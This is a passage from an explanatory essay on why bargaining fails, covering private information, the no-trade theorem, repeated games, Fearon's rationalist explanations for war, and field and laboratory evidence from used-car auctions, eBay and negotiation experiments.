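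When the buyer's and seller's values can be anything from 0 to 1, a fixed price of ½ leads to trade a quarter of the time and an average gain of 1/8. That is three quarters of the gain under full information, and not far below the best possible without it. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is never more than half of the full-information gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

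Knowing that a gain exists removes much of the difficulty, but it doesn't settle how to divide the gain. *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2025) studies two parties who know everything about the possible agreements, including that some agreement is better for both than none, but neither knows how bad disagreement would be for the other.

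For example, suppose two people must agree on which of them gets a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. The more someone dislikes risk, the better the certain 25 cents looks compared with a chance of the dollar. If both knew how the other felt about risk, the standard bargaining solutions would give the more cautious person a better chance of winning. But if attitudes to risk are private, anyone can claim to be cautious. Van Damme and Lang show that if both are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, a procedure that treats them alike and always awards the dollar must toss a fair coin.

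More generally, when the parties can only trade one party's payoff for the other's at a constant rate, and every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible, either their private alternatives make no difference to what they expect from the bargain, or they sometimes fail to agree. Van Damme and Lang's result implies that negotiators who follow the common advice to improve their best alternative to an agreement may gain nothing if the other side can't see that alternative.

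Sometimes no fixed division is good enough for everyone. Suppose two people bargain over the chance of winning a prize worth 1. Each has an alternative worth either 0.2 or 0.6, and both know that they can't both have the better one. Their alternatives then add up to at most 0.8, so there is always some lottery that both would prefer. But a person with the better alternative must get at least 0.6, and either person could have it. If each person's expected share can't depend on what they claim their alternative is worth, each must be offered at least 0.6, for a total of at least 1.2, which is more than the prize is worth.

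Van Damme and Lang prove that in such cases no procedure that both parties would willingly join can reach an efficient agreement after every pair of claims. A mediator could sometimes deter false claims by cancelling the deal if both parties claimed 0.6, since one of them must be lying. But both would then want to reopen the talks, and if they expect to do so, the threat of cancellation doesn't deter them from lying.

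### Reading the other side's willingness

So far, each party has known its own gain and been unsure only about the other's. When one party has private information about facts that matter to both, its willingness to trade can be a reason for the other to refuse.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). To put it in terms of the weather, suppose Ann and Ben consider an even bet of one dollar, which Ann wins if it rains tomorrow and Ben wins if it doesn't. Unlike in their earlier bet, they start with the same beliefs. An instrument gives a reading from 1 to 5, and each learns something about it.

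| Reading | Probability of this reading and rain | Probability of this reading and no rain | Ann learns | Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the reading is 3. Ann learns that it is 3 or 4, which makes the chance of rain two thirds. Ben learns that it is 2 or 3, which makes the chance of no rain two thirds. Each expects to win a third of a dollar on average, so both want to bet. But each can learn more by thinking about when the other would accept.

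- If the reading is 1, Ben knows that rain is likely and refuses. So if Ann has learned "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the reading must be 2, when rain is unlikely. Ann should refuse.
- If the reading is 5, Ann refuses. So if Ben has learned "4 or 5" and Ann accepts, the reading must be 4, when rain is likely. Ben should refuse.
- If Ann has learned "3 or 4", she now knows that Ben will accept only if the reading is 3. Rain then has an even chance, and she can expect to win nothing. The same is true of Ben if he has learned "2 or 3".

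If they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet at all. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem generalises this. Suppose that traders start from a Pareto optimal position, none of them likes risk for its own sake, and they agree on how to interpret any evidence. They then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a certain trade, then nobody strictly gains from it. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

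The proof is by contradiction. If the traders could all gain from a new trade in circumstances they would all recognise, they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. That agreement would have improved on their starting position, but no such improvement was possible. Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

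The theorem assumes people who start with different beliefs have already made all the bets those beliefs support, so it doesn't rule out such bets. It also doesn't apply if the starting position leaves room to gain. For example, a farmer with no insurance against a dry summer can still benefit from trading with someone who knows more about the weather. But the farmer has to wonder whether the other person is selling insurance or making a good bet, and may turn down a deal that would have helped both.

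When two people fail to make a deal that each privately thought was worthwhile, they may not have lost any real gain. Their expectations may have been mistaken, and each would have corrected theirs by working out why the other was willing to make the deal.

### Keeping an agreement

Parties who have found a deal that benefits them all may still be unable to rely on each other to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by confessing even after both have promised to stay silent. But if they face the same choice many times, each can make their future silence depend on what the other does now.

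Suppose each suspect stays silent until the other confesses, and confesses every time after that. In Narahari's numbers, a suspect who breaks the agreement gets −1 instead of −2 this time, a gain of 1. From then on both confess, and the suspect gets −5 instead of −2, a loss of 3 each time. If δ is how much a suspect values the next round compared with the current one, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

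3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least ¼. The suspects don't need a court to enforce their agreement, but they do need to see what the other did and to expect to meet again.

This is an example of what game theorists call the folk theorem, because it was common wisdom in the field before anyone published it. Consider the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a party if it responds as well as it can. With two parties, this is the same as the guaranteed payoff in Treutlein's example. The theorem says that if the parties are patient enough and can see each other's actions, repeated play can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each party more than this minimum. (With three or more parties, it needs a further technical condition.)

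No equilibrium can give a party less than its minimum, because the party could do better by ignoring the arrangement and protecting itself in every round. The suspects, for instance, can't sustain a coin toss over who confesses, because each would do better on average by always confessing.

Repetition therefore helps parties to reach gains that are already there, but it doesn't supply gains that are missing. In matching pennies, each player can secure an average of half a point per round, and there is only one point to win. However long they play, neither can get more than half without the other getting less. (This assumes that they value future rounds equally. If one is less patient, both may gain by letting that player win early and the other win later.)

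The theorem also does not imply that patient parties will cooperate. If each suspect expects the other always to confess, confessing every time is still an equilibrium. Repetition can also sustain bad agreements. In Treutlein's example of threats, the agreement worth (2.5, 4.75) gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs, so repeated play can sustain it, even though player 1 does better at the Nash equilibrium.

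### Why states go to war

War is a particularly costly way of failing to agree. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins by showing that two states should almost always be able to find something better. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them the equivalent of c(A) and c(B). A then expects p − c(A) from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c(B), so both prefer peace if A's share is between

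p − c(A) and p + c(B).

If the odds are even and fighting costs each side 0.1, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory is better for both than fighting. If the costs were only 0.01 each, the range would shrink to between 0.49 and 0.51, but it would still exist.

An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides didn't agree on a division that would have spared both the losses of fighting. Saying that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world government existed to stop them, doesn't explain this. Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy risk, that they can divide what is at stake, and that there is one true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently.

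Leaders may know things about their own strength or determination that the other side doesn't. Suppose A knows that the odds are even and that its own costs are 0.1, but thinks B's costs are equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If A demands 0.6 of the territory, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give in only if its costs are high, and will otherwise fight. But A then expects

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.65,

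so the larger demand is the better gamble, although it leads to war half the time.

A can't solve the problem by asking B how bad a war would be for it. B does best to give whichever answer leads A to demand less, whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from the answer. B can be more convincing by doing something that a less determined state wouldn't risk, such as mobilising its army, but this can make war more likely.

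Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had a reason to issue such a warning whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning did little to change German leaders' minds.

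States may also disagree about who would win. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent, each expects 0.55 from fighting, and no division satisfies both. Like Ann and Ben, they should each become less confident on learning that the other is confident too. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but that may mean revealing their plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but they couldn't convince Russia of their army's quality just by announcing it.

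Even parties who know each other's preferences may fail to agree if they can't see offers clearly. Wolitzky, in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, shows that a party that observes offers imperfectly must sometimes reject them, because if it always accepted, the other side could offer less without risking rejection.

Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always commit themselves to a bargain. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year for five years, and a war costs each side a tenth of the value still at stake. The odds are even this year, but from next year B will be strong enough to win nine times out of ten. If they fight now, each expects

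½ × 5 − 0.5 = 2.

Sharing the territory equally for five years would give each side 2.5. But next year, with four years left, B will expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 = 3.2 from a war and will accept nothing less, leaving at most 0.8 for A. So even if A had the whole territory this year, it could count on at most 1.8 in total. Both would have preferred equal shares, but A attacks now because B can't commit to not using its strength later.

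Fearon also considers disputes over things that states can't divide, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. States can usually offer money or link one issue to another, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really another commitment problem, like that of the two sisters, who needed a way to hold the loser to the coin toss.

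Particular wars are still hard to predict, because a demand of 0.9 can lead to war or peace depending on something A can't observe. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

### Failed deals over cars and eBay listings

It is hard to tell how often real negotiators miss a joint gain, because when talks fail, an outsider usually can't see what either side would have accepted. Larsen notes in *The losses from failed negotiations* that nearly all academic studies of real bargaining data assume the parties agree whenever both could gain, for example by using models based on the Nash solution.

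Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, found a way around this in the American wholesale market for used cars, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each car goes to auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below it, the bidder and the seller bargain by exchanging offers. Larsen analysed about 265,000 such cases. The bids show roughly what the cars are worth to buyers. The sellers' first responses limit what the cars could be worth to sellers, because a seller who accepts the auction price must value the car at no more than that price.

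About 35 per cent of the negotiations failed. Larsen estimates that in more than half of these failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that failed despite a possible gain | 17.2–22.5% | 19.9–23.5% |
| Share of the possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Average shortfall from the best procedure under private information | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |

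Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem explains little of this loss. By Larsen's estimate, the best possible procedure when traders have private information would lose only 9 to 59 dollars compared with full information. It would miss some trades, but mainly ones with little to gain. The actual bargaining did much worse, perhaps because exchanging offers is a poor procedure, because the traders had settled into a wasteful way of doing it, or because the theoretically best procedure is too complicated to use.

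Whether parties agree also depends on who mediates. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that a company's employees mediated by telephone. High-performing mediators were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. They did so by helping traders agree faster, not by keeping them talking when they disagreed.

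Consumers also have trouble agreeing. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, examined 88 million eBay listings whose sellers invited offers below the listed price. Buyers made an offer on more than 25 million of them, and each side could then make up to three offers. According to the published version, a third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Most of the others ended in a delayed agreement or no deal.

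These counts alone don't show how many buyers and sellers could both have gained. To estimate this, Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, first assume only that people accept and reject offers rationally, then add stronger assumptions about how people choose their own offers. For the median product, they find that 37 per cent of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

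Some eBay users seem to care about more than the price. Backus and colleagues found that people often propose a price halfway between their own last offer and the other side's. The other side is more likely to accept such an offer than some offers that would have left it with more money. If people turn down prices they think are unfair, they can miss gains even when neither side is bluffing.

### Gains that nobody notices

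Laboratory experiments can measure missed gains more directly, because the experimenter decides what each outcome is worth. In experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs of people bargain over points that were worth more money to one person than to the other. Both could always gain by agreeing, but 10 to 20 per cent of pairs failed to. They seem to have failed because equal points and equal money both looked like natural divisions, and each person could insist on the one that favoured them.

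Negotiators can also reach an agreement but miss part of the gain. Suppose a company and a new employee are negotiating over salary and location. Both would prefer Leeds to London, but each assumes the other wants London, so they agree to split the week between the two cities. In 1996, the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments in which negotiators shared some interests. About half the time, the participants failed to realise that they wanted the same thing. They tended to assume that whatever was good for the other side must be bad for them.

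Overconfidence is another obstacle to agreement. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports an experiment in which pairs of people did either an easy or a hard task and then bargained over a joint surplus. People tend to overrate themselves compared with others when a task is easy, and pairs who had done the easy task failed to agree more than three times as often as those who had done the hard one. The failures came when the surplus was small. When it was large, every pair who had done the easy task agreed, and most split the surplus equally.
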